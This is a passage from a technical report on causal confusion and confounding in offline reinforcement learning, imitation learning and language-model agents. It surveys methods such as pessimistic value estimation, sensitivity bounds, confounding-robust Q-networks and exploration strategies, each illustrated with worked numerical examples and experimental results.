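| Greedy | 100%, 80% | A | 50 | 0 | −20 | 30 |
| Pessimistic | 40%, 77% | B | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy learner's value estimates may be right on average across all actions, but it uses the same log to estimate values and to choose an action, so it tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated.

A pessimist subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from each estimate. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, every unpenalised estimate is within Γ of the truth. After the subtraction no estimate is too high, and none is too low by more than 2Γ. The spurious correlation term therefore can't be positive, and the shortfall is at most

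2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

This limit depends only on how well the log covers the best policy's actions. For script B, Γ is about 2.5 points. If the intervals are right, the pessimistic learner therefore loses at most about 5 points, however badly the engineers tested the other script. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same data when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

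The guarantee is nearly useless if the best action is one that people rarely tried. If A really works 95% of the time, the pessimistic learner still chooses B, which works 15 percentage points less often, and it never discovers the mistake because it never tries A. An agent that is allowed to explore can add Γ instead of subtracting it, which gives uncertain actions a bonus. It would try A and soon learn how well it works.

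### SCORE

Errors can also build up over several steps. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a society in which good deeds make a good end more likely, but don't guarantee it. Most people behave well, and if the few wrongdoers on record happen to end well, a robot that ignores uncertainty will learn that bad behaviour leads to a good end.

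Their algorithm, SCORE, applies pessimism to tasks too complex for anyone to calculate Γ exactly. It trains several neural networks, usually five, on resampled data and uses the standard deviation u of their value estimates as the measure of uncertainty. Each network learns to predict

r + γ · Q′(s′, a′) − β · u(s, a)

where r is the recorded reward, Q′(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the next step, and β sets the degree of pessimism. SCORE also penalises actions that differ from those in the log, but this penalty fades during training. The agent therefore begins close to past behaviour and ends up relying on pessimism.

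Deng and colleagues tested SCORE on D4RL, a benchmark of logs from simulated robots, using three robots with five logs each. The controllers that produced the logs ranged from random to expert. SCORE performed better overall than eight earlier methods and trained about three times as fast as PBRL, one of the two strongest of them. When they removed the uncertainty penalty, performance on one walking task collapsed as the value estimates rose. SCORE worked about equally well with β anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. With β at 2.0, the value estimates became extremely low and the agent learned little from the log.

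These results support pessimism when data are scarce. They provide little evidence about confounding, because the logs record the same state that the controllers acted on.

### Confident and wrong

The proof makes one assumption about the log, which Jin and colleagues call compliance. Given the recorded situation and action, rewards and next states in the log must follow the same probabilities as in the real environment. They call this assumption minimal because it lets whoever produced the log choose actions in almost any way, even adversarially. But it fails if that person based their actions on something that is missing from the log and also affects the reward or next state.

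The server log without a load column fails this test. The server was healthy in 72% of the hours with a restart, but restarting every hour would keep it healthy only 60% of the time. If the log grows to 10,000 hours with a restart and 10,000 without, the 95% intervals are about 71% to 73% for restarting and 57% to 59% for not restarting. These intervals are narrow and don't overlap, so a pessimistic learner restarts every hour, although never restarting would keep the server healthy 70% of the time.

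The spurious correlation term in the decomposition is now +11 points, because the true rate for restarting is 11 points below the low end of its interval. Intrinsic uncertainty adds 13 points and optimisation error subtracts 14, so the three terms sum to the real loss of 10 points.

More data makes the mistake more likely. Restarting would look better about 67% of the time with ten hours of each kind, and 98% of the time with 100 hours. The greedy learner makes the same mistake, because the two actions are equally common in the log and so have nearly equal penalties.

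"Spurious correlation" therefore has two meanings. Jin and colleagues use it for a link between a learner's choices and its estimation errors. This link arises by chance and shrinks as the log grows. In the restart log, the spurious correlation is between restarts and health. The load causes it, so a larger log makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but does not remove it.

Pessimism can even lead an agent to act on a confounded correlation when a greedy learner would not. Suppose the agent also has results from 40 hours in which it rerouted traffic because of a coin toss. The server was healthy in 30 of those hours, or 75%, which is also the true rate. The greedy learner reroutes, because 75% is higher than the 72% for restarting. The pessimist compares the low ends of its intervals, which are 59% for rerouting (the interval runs up to 87%) and 71% for restarting. It therefore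 restarts, and the server is healthy only 60% of the time. Its intervals measure only sampling error, so it prefers the large confounded log to the small randomised experiment.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats gaps in the data and confounding as separate problems, the first needing conservative objectives and the second needing causal adjustment. In *BECAUSE*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested both remedies in one system, which learns a sparse causal model from logs and then plans pessimistically. The tasks involved lifting objects, unlocking doors and simulated traffic. In one task, a cube's colour predicted its position during training, but this relationship changed in the test.

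| Version | Success in familiar conditions | Success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Optimistic planning | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| No causal discovery | 57.9% | 33.2% |

Pessimism helped, but it did not make up for the missing causal model.

### Intervals that allow for a hidden cause

Sensitivity analysis widens the intervals to cover confounding as well. The designer chooses a limit Λ and assumes that no hidden cause multiplies or divides the odds of an action by more than Λ. Setting Λ to 1 assumes no confounding. The method then finds the best and worst results that any hidden cause within the limit could produce.

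In the restart log, the overall odds of a restart are 1 to 1. They are 4 to 1 at low load and 1 to 4 at high load, so the correct limit is 4. The chance of a restart in any hour is then between 20% and 80%, and each hour with a restart stands for between 1.25 and 5 hours of the whole log. The worst case for restarting gives every healthy hour the lowest weight:

0.5 × 72% × 1.25 = 45%

The full interval for restarting runs from 45% to 83%, and the one for never restarting runs from 36% to 74%. Each interval now contains the true rate, but an agent that compares the low ends still restarts. No other value of Λ would change that, because when two actions are equally common in a log, the one with the better record always has the better worst case.

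The intervals are too wide for the log to settle the question. They begin to overlap at Λ = 1.5, and a hidden cause of that strength could produce the whole 14-point advantage even if restarts did nothing. When a range is this wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the estimate without more data that resolve the confounding. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, which is to act only when the low end of the range exceeds a threshold. The engineers' record of 65% is a natural threshold here. An agent that allows for any Λ above 1.5 would then leave the decisions to the engineers.

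The designer can't determine the right value of Λ from the log and has to judge how much the engineers knew that nobody recorded. The intervals also widen quickly when hidden causes affect a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes tests on sepsis treatment and on a trial for autistic children, using a similar limit that compares the odds for two patients with the same record. Conclusions held at limits above 5 when hidden causes affected only one decision, but the bounds became uninformative at about 1.5 when hidden causes affected every decision. The factors multiply across decisions, so a factor of 1.5 at each of five decisions becomes about 7.6.

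Such methods can still change a decision. The same survey reports an analysis of intensive-care records with Λ between 1.4 and 2.5. The robust policy for sepsis gave less fluid and more vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which is consistent with earlier clinical meta-analyses.

Loose bounds can make an agent more cautious than its chosen limit requires. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives sharp bounds, the tightest that the data and the limit allow. Overestimating the confounding has a similar effect. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients have diabetes but the learner can't see which ones. Ignoring the hidden condition gave inaccurate value estimates. The robust method found policies that improved on the recorded treatment, but it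 underestimated the improvement, especially for patients without diabetes, because its stand-in for the hidden condition exaggerated the confounding.

### A worst-case Q-network

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the value of each action, for example from the image on a game screen. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version that needs no limit on the strength of the confounding. In situation s, it values action x at

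P(x | s) · [average of r + γ · V(s′)] + P(not x | s) · [r_min + γ · V_min]

The first part of the formula covers the times when the demonstrator took x, and uses the recorded reward r and the value V of the next state. The second part covers the times when the demonstrator did something else. Nobody knows what x would have led to in those cases, so the formula assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state.

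Li and colleagues illustrate the need for this with Pong, a table-tennis video game. A skilled demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent finds that centre shots nearly always work. Suppose 10% of the demonstrator's shots go to the centre and 95% of those succeed, while 60% of the other shots succeed. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and we ignore later steps, the formula values centre shots at 0.095 and other shots at 0.54, so the learner no longer overrates centre shots.

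They hid parts of the screen in 12 Atari games and trained each agent for a million steps. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, the new network averaged 1.04, while an ordinary one trained on the same demonstrations averaged 0.10. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the new network scored 21.0 and the ordinary one −20.8. The new network beat the demonstrator in seven games. It often played cautiously. In Gopher, it waited near the middle for the gopher to surface instead of chasing it underground, and scored about 7,300 against the demonstrator's 5,500. In Breakout, it scored 131 against the demonstrator's 219.

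The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from allowing for confounding, since none of the rival networks was pessimistic. The games also suited the method because the hidden information wasn't essential; an agent can win at Pong, for example, without seeing the opponent. This differs from the case of the engineer who hears a faulty fan, where the hidden information is essential.

The formula also favours actions that the demonstrator took often, which helps when the demonstrator is skilled. For the restart log, it gives the same lower bounds as the earlier intervals that allowed for any hidden cause, so this agent would restart too.

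### Pessimistic hints and optimistic ones

If the agent is allowed to experiment later, it can use the log for hints about what to try. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested this on 18 simulated robot tasks. The logs came from controllers with full sensors, while each learner lacked one or more of the readings. The learners practised in the simulator and received a small bonus for reaching states that looked valuable in the log. In theory, such bonuses don't change which policy is best, so bad hints should only slow learning down.

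Learners given hints from conservative Q-learning, a standard pessimistic method, did worse than learners with no log, averaging 0.85 times their score. Hints from an optimistic bound that allowed for confounding raised the average to 1.29 times the no-log score, with a median of 1.09. For a hopping robot that couldn't sense its thigh angle, the scores were 1,096 with the pessimistic hints, 1,450 with none and 2,762 with the optimistic ones. Results varied widely between runs, and neither kind of hint helped much when the robot couldn't sense any of its joint angles.

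The two kinds of hint differ in optimism and in their treatment of confounding, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. Optimism is also less risky in a simulator, where the learner can try a promising action and find out if it fails. An agent with only the log would never get that correction.

### Removing the confounding first

Pessimism works as intended if the agent first identifies the true effect and then allows for the sampling error that remains. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) takes this approach, using instruments, such as the random prompts to restart, to remove confounding. The method keeps every model that fits the data well enough, finds each policy's worst result under those models, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

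If the effect of a restart is the same in every hour, data from 10,000 hours with the prompts from the earlier example and 10,000 hours without them would put that effect between about −17 and −3 percentage points. A pessimistic learner that used the prompts would therefore not restart the server, although the ordinary log of the same size suggested a gain of 14 points.

The method can also combine logs from places that differ from the one where the agent will work. Suppose restarts do more harm in a hot room, lowering health by 15 points instead of 5. One data centre runs the same software as the target but is hot only 20% of the time. A second runs different software but, like the target, is hot 60% of the time. The first shows the effect of a restart at each temperature, and the second shows how common each temperature is. If w is the temperature and x is whatever else the agent observes,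 the combination is

P_target(y | x, do(a)) = Σ_w P₁(y | x, w, do(a)) · P₂(w | x)

For the target, this gives an average effect of −11 points, compared with −7 in the first data centre.

Liao and colleagues prove that, for one-step decisions with simple enough models, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smallest log, so four times as much data halves it. They extend the method to sequences of decisions and report supporting results from simulations, though they built those simulations to satisfy the method's assumptions. The logs must cover what the best policy would do, and the instruments must be valid. If an instrument is invalid, more data would again narrow the pessimist's interval around the wrong number.

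## Experiments with reinforcement-learning and imitation agents

A neural network that learns to drive from recordings can predict the driver's choices almost perfectly and still drive badly. One reason is causal confusion, in which a trained agent relies on something correlated with the true cause instead of the cause itself. Since 2019, researchers have deliberately produced this failure in games, simulated traffic and robots, and have tried to correct it using few or no experiments.

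### More information, worse imitation

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One imitator learns from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the imitator trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the one trained with it has learned to brake when the light is on.

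An imitator that makes this mistake can still score well on recorded driving. Suppose that in 1,000 frames of video the driver brakes ten separate times, for several frames each time. An imitator that just repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the 20 frames where braking starts or stops, so it is 98% accurate. If it then drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action and never starts to brake.

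De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to what the imitator saw, for example as a small number on the game screen. In the other version, the imitator saw either random noise in its place or the unaltered game. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

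Imitators without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never came close. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse. Someone choosing between imitators in the usual way, by testing their predictions on unseen recordings, would therefore have picked the worse player.

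Causal discovery from the recordings alone didn't help either. In the hill task, the car's position and speed cause the expert's action, and the previous action is only a correlate. But once the previous state and action were known, position gave just 0.013 bits of further information about the expert's next action, speed 0.019 and the correlate 0.027. A standard algorithm would have identified none of them as a cause. The task violates the assumption of faithfulness because the car's position and speed follow almost exactly from their previous values.

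### Using a few trials to choose a policy

The imitator therefore needs some experiments. De Haan and colleagues propose first training one network to act on any subset of the variables. The hill task has three variables, so there are eight subsets, each corresponding to a causal graph of the expert's decisions. During training, the program hides a random subset of the variables and tells the network which ones are left.

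The program then picks a subset of the variables, lets the corresponding policy act for one episode, and records the score. After each episode it fits a regression that gives every variable a weight, based on whether policies that use it tend to score higher. It tries promising subsets more often and finally keeps the variables that raise the score. The weights are important when there are many variables. De Haan and colleagues compressed each Pong image into 30 numbers, which have more than a billion subsets but need only 30 weights.

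The other version of the repair uses an expert instead of a score. The program runs a mixture of the candidate policies, finds the situations where they disagree most, and collects the expert's choice of action in each. It then chooses the subset whose policy best matches those choices.

In the hill and hopping tasks, a few dozen trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Trials also worked in the three Atari games, and in two of them the repaired imitator matched one that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries helped in the hill and hopping tasks. DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert about situations the imitator gets into, needed hundreds of queries to do as well in the hill task and tens of thousands in the hopping task. Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert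 is an imperfect predictor of score.

An alternative method, GAIL, trains in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's. On the hopping task, adding the previous action to its input did not significantly change its performance, so unrestricted practice seems to have prevented the confusion. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

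Both versions of the repair require candidate policies, including bad ones, to act. In the driving example, some candidates ignore pedestrians. An agent that isn't allowed to take such risks would have to run its trials in a simulator or let the expert keep control of the brakes.

### Agents that explore too little

*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that many agents that learn by acting become causally confused if they explore too little, although they see the results of their own choices. This was true even of algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees, under which the agent will, with high probability, act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

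This kind of guarantee covers only mistakes that reduce the agent's reward during training. Lyle proposed a traffic simulation in which an agent drives behind other vehicles in a row and must cross a traffic light. If there is always a vehicle ahead that obeys the light, the agent can earn full reward by stopping whenever that vehicle stops. The guarantee then holds even though the agent has learned nothing about traffic lights, and the first time it reaches a red light at the front of the queue, it drives through. Lyle and colleagues report that even mild changes in conditions can cause catastrophic failures.

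Their remedy is an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe it as forcing the agent to visit states that challenge the correlations it may have learned. In the traffic example, the agent would have to get to the front of the queue while the light is red. The strategy avoided causal confusion better than the best existing methods on a range of tasks, and its agents coped better with new conditions.

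This is direct evidence that too little exploration can lead agents that learn from their own actions to mistake correlates for causes. More exploration fixes this only if the agent is allowed to enter states where the cause and the correlate occur separately. If a safety rule required the agent to stay behind another vehicle at every light, it would never face a light with no vehicle ahead, so it could not learn whether the light itself matters.

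Gajcin and Dusparic look for confusion after training instead. Their algorithm sets one feature of a simulated situation to an unusual value and runs the trained policy from there. For a medical system that recommends urgent care for heart attacks, the algorithm might remove the patient's arm pain and check whether the recommendation changes. The policy could fail just because the change made the task harder, so the algorithm also runs policies trained on other subsets of the features. If one of them does much better, the original policy was probably relying on a correlate.

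### Habits that form when exploration stops

Agents can also create a correlate through their own behaviour, which the earlier section on safety rules called policy confounding. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, which it can remember, and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for the right goal, and loses 1 for the wrong one and 0.1 for every step.

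Once the agent has learned the shortest path to each goal, it no longer needs its memory. It takes the upper path only after a green signal and the lower path only after a purple one, so it can choose where to go from its location alone. On its usual paths, the agent always receives a reward of +1 at the green goal. If someone placed it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

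Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. An agent that has forgotten the signal then goes to the wrong goal. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's actions, at first improved both with and without ice. Once they settled on their preferred paths, their scores with ice began to fall, although they still did well in the original maze. The same happened in two other small environments. In one, the agent could see everything it needed but learned to ignore part of it.

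Agents trained with DQN, a method that also learns from stored past experience, kept performing well on ice when they stored the last 100,000 steps. When they stored only the last 10,000, their scores on ice fell. The agents took random actions less and less often and stopped after 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the smaller store no longer held any of that early exploration, while the larger one would keep some of it until step 120,000.

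More exploration also prevented the problem in the maze. DQN agents with the small store did well on ice if they kept acting at random 10% of the time. PPO agents also did well if a random action replaced their chosen one 20% of the time. But in an environment where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door, random actions weren't always enough to break the habit.

The small-store DQN comparison varied only the amount of exploration, so it shows clearly that stopping exploration can cause confusion. It also shows that old records can protect an agent that has stopped exploring, provided that they are varied and the agent keeps learning from them. An agent that stays close to past behaviour lacks this protection if that behaviour was always the same. Its habit does no harm until something, possibly an emergency, pushes it off its usual path.

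### Rewarding an agent for testing its model

Random exploration can miss the evidence needed to tell a spurious correlation from a cause. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, compare this to learning to predict sunrise from a rooster's crow. Someone who never leaves the farm has no reason to prefer an imprecise measurement of the sun's position over the crow. The crow fails as a predictor only in places without roosters, which few random walks reach.

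They make this precise with a small environment, to which we have added example numbers. An agent can predict its reward from a noisy sensor that is wrong 5% of the time, or from a cue that is always right in one place and always wrong in another. Reaching the second place takes eleven correct moves in a row, and a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random reaches it about once in 1,000 episodes, so the cue is wrong in only 0.1% of its data and the agent will rely on it. If the agent deliberately went to the second place, the cue would be wrong every time.

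Volodin and colleagues therefore define the right causal graph G* as the one whose prediction error L is smallest under the policy π that makes it look worst:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Their method searches for such policies by rewarding the agent for trying to disprove its own model. If the model has an arrow showing that A raises B, the agent earns a reward for making A as high and B as low as possible. The method then fits a new model to the old and new data combined and designs another test.

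The researchers tested this in a small grid world where a player eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests, and where a button switches a lamp that has no effect on the reward. The resulting causal models were more accurate than those learned from random actions or from an agent that pursued the game's own reward. This doesn't show that the agent would go on to play better, and the researchers had chosen the variables for it.

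Such rewards could conflict with a safety constraint. To test whether food restores health, this method would reward the agent for eating while keeping its health as low as possible, and in this game an episode ends when health reaches zero. Designers could exclude dangerous tests, but the agent could not then correct the parts of its model that only those tests could disprove.

### Getting more out of a fixed log

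When an agent can't experiment at all, its log may still contain a few cases in which the cause and its usual correlate don't occur together. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether an agent learns better if it trains on these cases more often. The agent isn't told which cases they are, so it samples examples either in proportion to how much several networks trained on the same data differ in their estimates of an action's value, or in proportion to its own prediction error.

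If 2% of the examples in a log contradict the correlate, a random batch of 100 contains about two of them. If the agent is ten times as likely to pick an example that contradicts the correlate as one that doesn't, the batch contains about 17.

In one experiment, they adapted Lyle's traffic simulation by adding a tile that turned yellow whenever the vehicle ahead stopped, like a brake light. Obeying the tile was the best policy in 98% of the log. They tested the agents in four situations, including a red light with no vehicle ahead and a green light with a misleading yellow tile. All the agents used conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method described earlier, which also penalises actions that differ from those in the log.

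With ordinary random sampling, the tile quadrupled the training time needed to reach a good policy. With selective sampling, agents learned about as fast as they did without the tile, though results for the version based on prediction error varied widely between runs. In a maze task, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 episodes and in a random place in 200. Selective sampling matched ordinary sampling's best score in half as many training steps.

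The gain was larger in Enduro, an Atari racing game, where the screen displayed the previous action. Selective sampling raised the best score by about 40%. With only 70% of the log, the selective methods scored between 810 and 850, compared with 660 for ordinary sampling with the whole log. Choosing examples better therefore probably helped more than a larger log with the same imbalance would have.

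Selective sampling adds no information to the log. In the traffic task, ordinary sampling also overcame the confusion eventually, because the log contained counterexamples. If the tile had always matched the right action, neither method could have distinguished the tile from the cause.

A causal assumption can sometimes fill that gap. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) describes a kitchen robot that learns from recordings in which a robot slides open a cabinet only after opening the microwave. The trained robot may be unable to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. The paper's method estimates which objects the robot's action can affect at each moment, and replaces the states of the other objects with states from different recordings. This produces an artificial example in which the robot slides the cabinet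 open while the microwave is closed.

In simulated kitchen and object-moving tasks, robots trained on the combined data performed better in unfamiliar arrangements. The method assumes that objects rarely affect each other. If the microwave door blocked the cabinet, the robot would learn from an artificial example that showed something impossible.

### Varying where the demonstration starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for designers who can't interrupt an expert but can choose where each demonstration starts. The method varies the starting points to decide which observations to hide from the imitator. It doesn't require a reward function, questions to the expert or trials of partly trained policies.

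In the driving example, designers could start the car at random distances from a pedestrian. The distance affects both the camera's view of the pedestrian and whether the expert soon brakes, so the imitator should keep that part of the image. But the distance doesn't affect whether the brake light is on at the first moment, because the light depends on the pedal. The method hides an observation at every moment if no feature of the starting state is correlated with both that observation and the expert's later actions.

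Ordinary demonstrations might not reveal this. If some recordings began in the middle of braking for a pedestrian, the light and the distance would be correlated, and the method would not hide the light. Setting the starting state at random removes the correlation. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with reliable tests of correlation, the method never hides a true cause of the expert's actions, and that choosing the starting states helps it hide more of the variables that are only correlated with those actions.

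They assume that the expert follows the same rule throughout and reacts to an observation within a known time. They also need observations already separated into distinct factors, such as the light and the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues had found that mixing the three variables of the hill task together lowered the score after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165.

Pfrommer and colleagues applied the method to two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm. The method is attractive for an agent under a safety constraint because the expert stays in control throughout. The starting states must still be safe for the expert, so designers couldn't place a real car a metre from a pedestrian.

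### Following the expert's eyes

An expert can also supply causal information without answering any questions. For *GABRIL*, a gaze-based training method, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. The method rewards a network for predicting the expert's actions and penalises it when its internal activity focuses on different parts of the image from the expert's gaze.

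The program marks a blurred spot where the expert is looking. It adds fainter, wider spots for the moments just before and after, since people remember what they have just seen and often look at things shortly before they become important. The network needs the gaze data only during training.

In tests with misleading cues, gaze-based training improved on ordinary imitation by 179% more than the next best method did in the Atari games, and by 76% more in the driving simulator. For example, if the next best method raised a game score by 10 points, gaze-based training raised it by about 28. It also worked with limited gaze data and improved an earlier method when combined with it.

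The supporting proof assumes that irrelevant cues don't affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that such cues can distract even experts; a driver may well glance at the dashboard, for example. Gaze also doesn't show what an expert heard, so it wouldn't help with the engineer who restarts a server because its fan sounds wrong. It provides evidence about what caused the expert's action, but to improve on the expert, an agent also needs to know the action's effects.

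### Robots that follow the background

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar failure in a physical robot that had to remove a book from a shelf. The robot was supposed to pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. When tested in front of a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a stacked book, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts.

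A tool for diagnosing causal confusion can itself mistake a correlate for a cause. Demo-SCORE, a method for improving training data, learned to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones and identified a stacked book as the cause of the failures. The book was present when the robot failed, but the white background caused the failures. Cupid, another method, traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After Cupid rebalanced the demonstrations, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

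Some of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *CofactVLA* (2026) addresses cases where the robot ignores the instruction in a familiar scene and does what it usually does there. The method runs the model with and without the instruction. The output without the instruction shows what the robot would do based on the scene alone, and the method uses this output to reduce the scene's influence.

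A related method, BYOVLA, changes irrelevant parts of the camera image while the robot is operating. According to *What Matters, When?* (2026), BYOVLA showed that these models are sensitive to visual content unrelated to the task. The 2026 paper studies which visual cues mislead a robot, which object it then mistakes, and when the mistake starts to affect its behaviour.

Such experiments need few resources and are fairly safe because they change only the model's input. They could be run even on an agent that is forbidden to experiment on the world. They reveal which variables the model relies on, but finding out whether changing those variables would change outcomes requires evidence about the world.

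### How often does this happen without a planted correlate?

In most of these experiments, the researchers introduced the correlate themselves by displaying the previous action, adding a yellow tile, or pairing a white background with one movement in the demonstrations. They can therefore identify the cause of a failure by removing the correlate and comparing the results. These experiments don't show how often agents encounter such correlates in ordinary use.

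Gupta and colleagues are among the few to count how often this kind of confusion occurs. They trained agents on logs from 20 Atari games, with and without the previous action shown on the screen, and found it in only a few games. They chose Enduro for their main test because the effect was consistent there, so the average improvement across all 20 games would probably be smaller than the 40% they found on Enduro.

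Evidence also comes from tasks without a planted correlate. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which some imitators received the car's recent path as input and others did not. The path is natural to record, but it reveals the driver's previous actions. The imitators that received it predicted the expert's actions better but drove 145 units of distance on average, compared with 269 for the others. They also had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

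Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because these imitators also predicted better on recordings not used in training. But Wang and colleagues were not testing for causal confusion, and nobody hid the previous actions while leaving the rest of the path visible. Codevilla and colleagues later confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving simulations.

*Bad Habits* also weakens the objection, because the agent's own success made its location a substitute for the signal, without anyone having to add a correlate to the maze. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents used a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to choose their next action. These shortcuts work when every episode unfolds in nearly the same way, as also happens when a rule keeps an agent to one approved routine. Suau and colleagues did not measure how common the problem is in realistic settings,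 and their environments were small grids.

None of these studies settles whether cautious agents are confused more often than bold ones. Lyle et al. and Suau et al. show that agents that explore too little can become confused, but neither group studied agents that explore little because of a safety constraint. Gupta et al. trained only pessimistic learners on their 20 games, so their count can't show whether less pessimistic learners would have been confused in more or fewer of them.

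## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, so their training data resemble a huge observational log. Agents built on these models now deploy code, edit databases and run experiments. Such an agent may fail to distinguish the causes of an outcome from its correlates because it isn't allowed to experiment, or because it is allowed to but lacks the skill. Recent benchmarks mostly let the agent experiment and measure how well it does so.

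### Can a model learn about causes by reading?

A forum post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argues that bigger models and more text may not be enough for a model to learn what causes what. In its example, a person wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. A model that sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather learns, usually correctly, that shorts predict ice cream. But if an agent built on this model tries to sell ice cream by suggesting that customers wear shorts, sales won't rise.

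More data may not correct this. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time on sunny days and 25% on other days. In a town where 80% of shorts-wearing days are sunny, the right prediction for someone in shorts is 77%. In a town where only 20% are sunny, it is 38%. A model that can't tell the towns apart, and has equal data from both, learns 57.5%, which is wrong for both. A later post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, states in symbols that static text teaches a model P(X | Y), but to act well the model needs P(X | do(A)), where A is its own action.

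This is true of a model that sees only passive observations and has no information about the hidden cause, but a lot of text describes experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. They also argue that a passive learner can learn a strategy of experimenting and later use it to discover facts that were not in its training data.

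Researchers trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert. Each recording involved a new causal graph of five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on every variable in turn, was told which one to maximise, and then chose the best intervention. In every training graph, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect. The researchers then let the network act on graphs in which E depended mostly on D. It ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

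Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In their game, one property (colour, shape or texture) secretly determines which object earns a reward, and the player can alter objects to find out which property it is. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the secret property was always one of the same two. The model could then solve games in which the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

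Passive training can therefore teach the skill of experimenting, but it can't supply the missing facts. The five-variable network still needed to intervene when tested. Lampinen and colleagues add that their graphs were small and free of loops, and that active learning can be much more effective. A model that has read thousands of incident reports may know that it should toss a coin to decide whether to restart a server. But if its operator forbids restarts, it still has only the server's log, which fits two opposite explanations. Reading could help if someone had already published a trial of restarts on similar servers, though some benchmarks rule this out by giving the variables meaningless names.

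### Buying evidence

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of experimental skill. It tested 13 models in 3,802 simulated investigations. The agent has a budget and can buy observations or experiments, which cost more. An experiment splits a random sample in half and sets chosen variables to different values in the two halves. The agent then has to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate the strength of each effect. There are no hidden variables, but the agent can change only some of the visible ones.

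The task is harder because the agent must identify direct causes. Suppose each extra unit of cache adds 2 units of memory use, and each unit of memory use adds 3 milliseconds to the response time. An agent that adds one unit of cache sees the response time rise by 6 milliseconds and may mistakenly list cache size as a direct cause. If it holds memory use fixed while changing the cache, the response time stays the same. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment.

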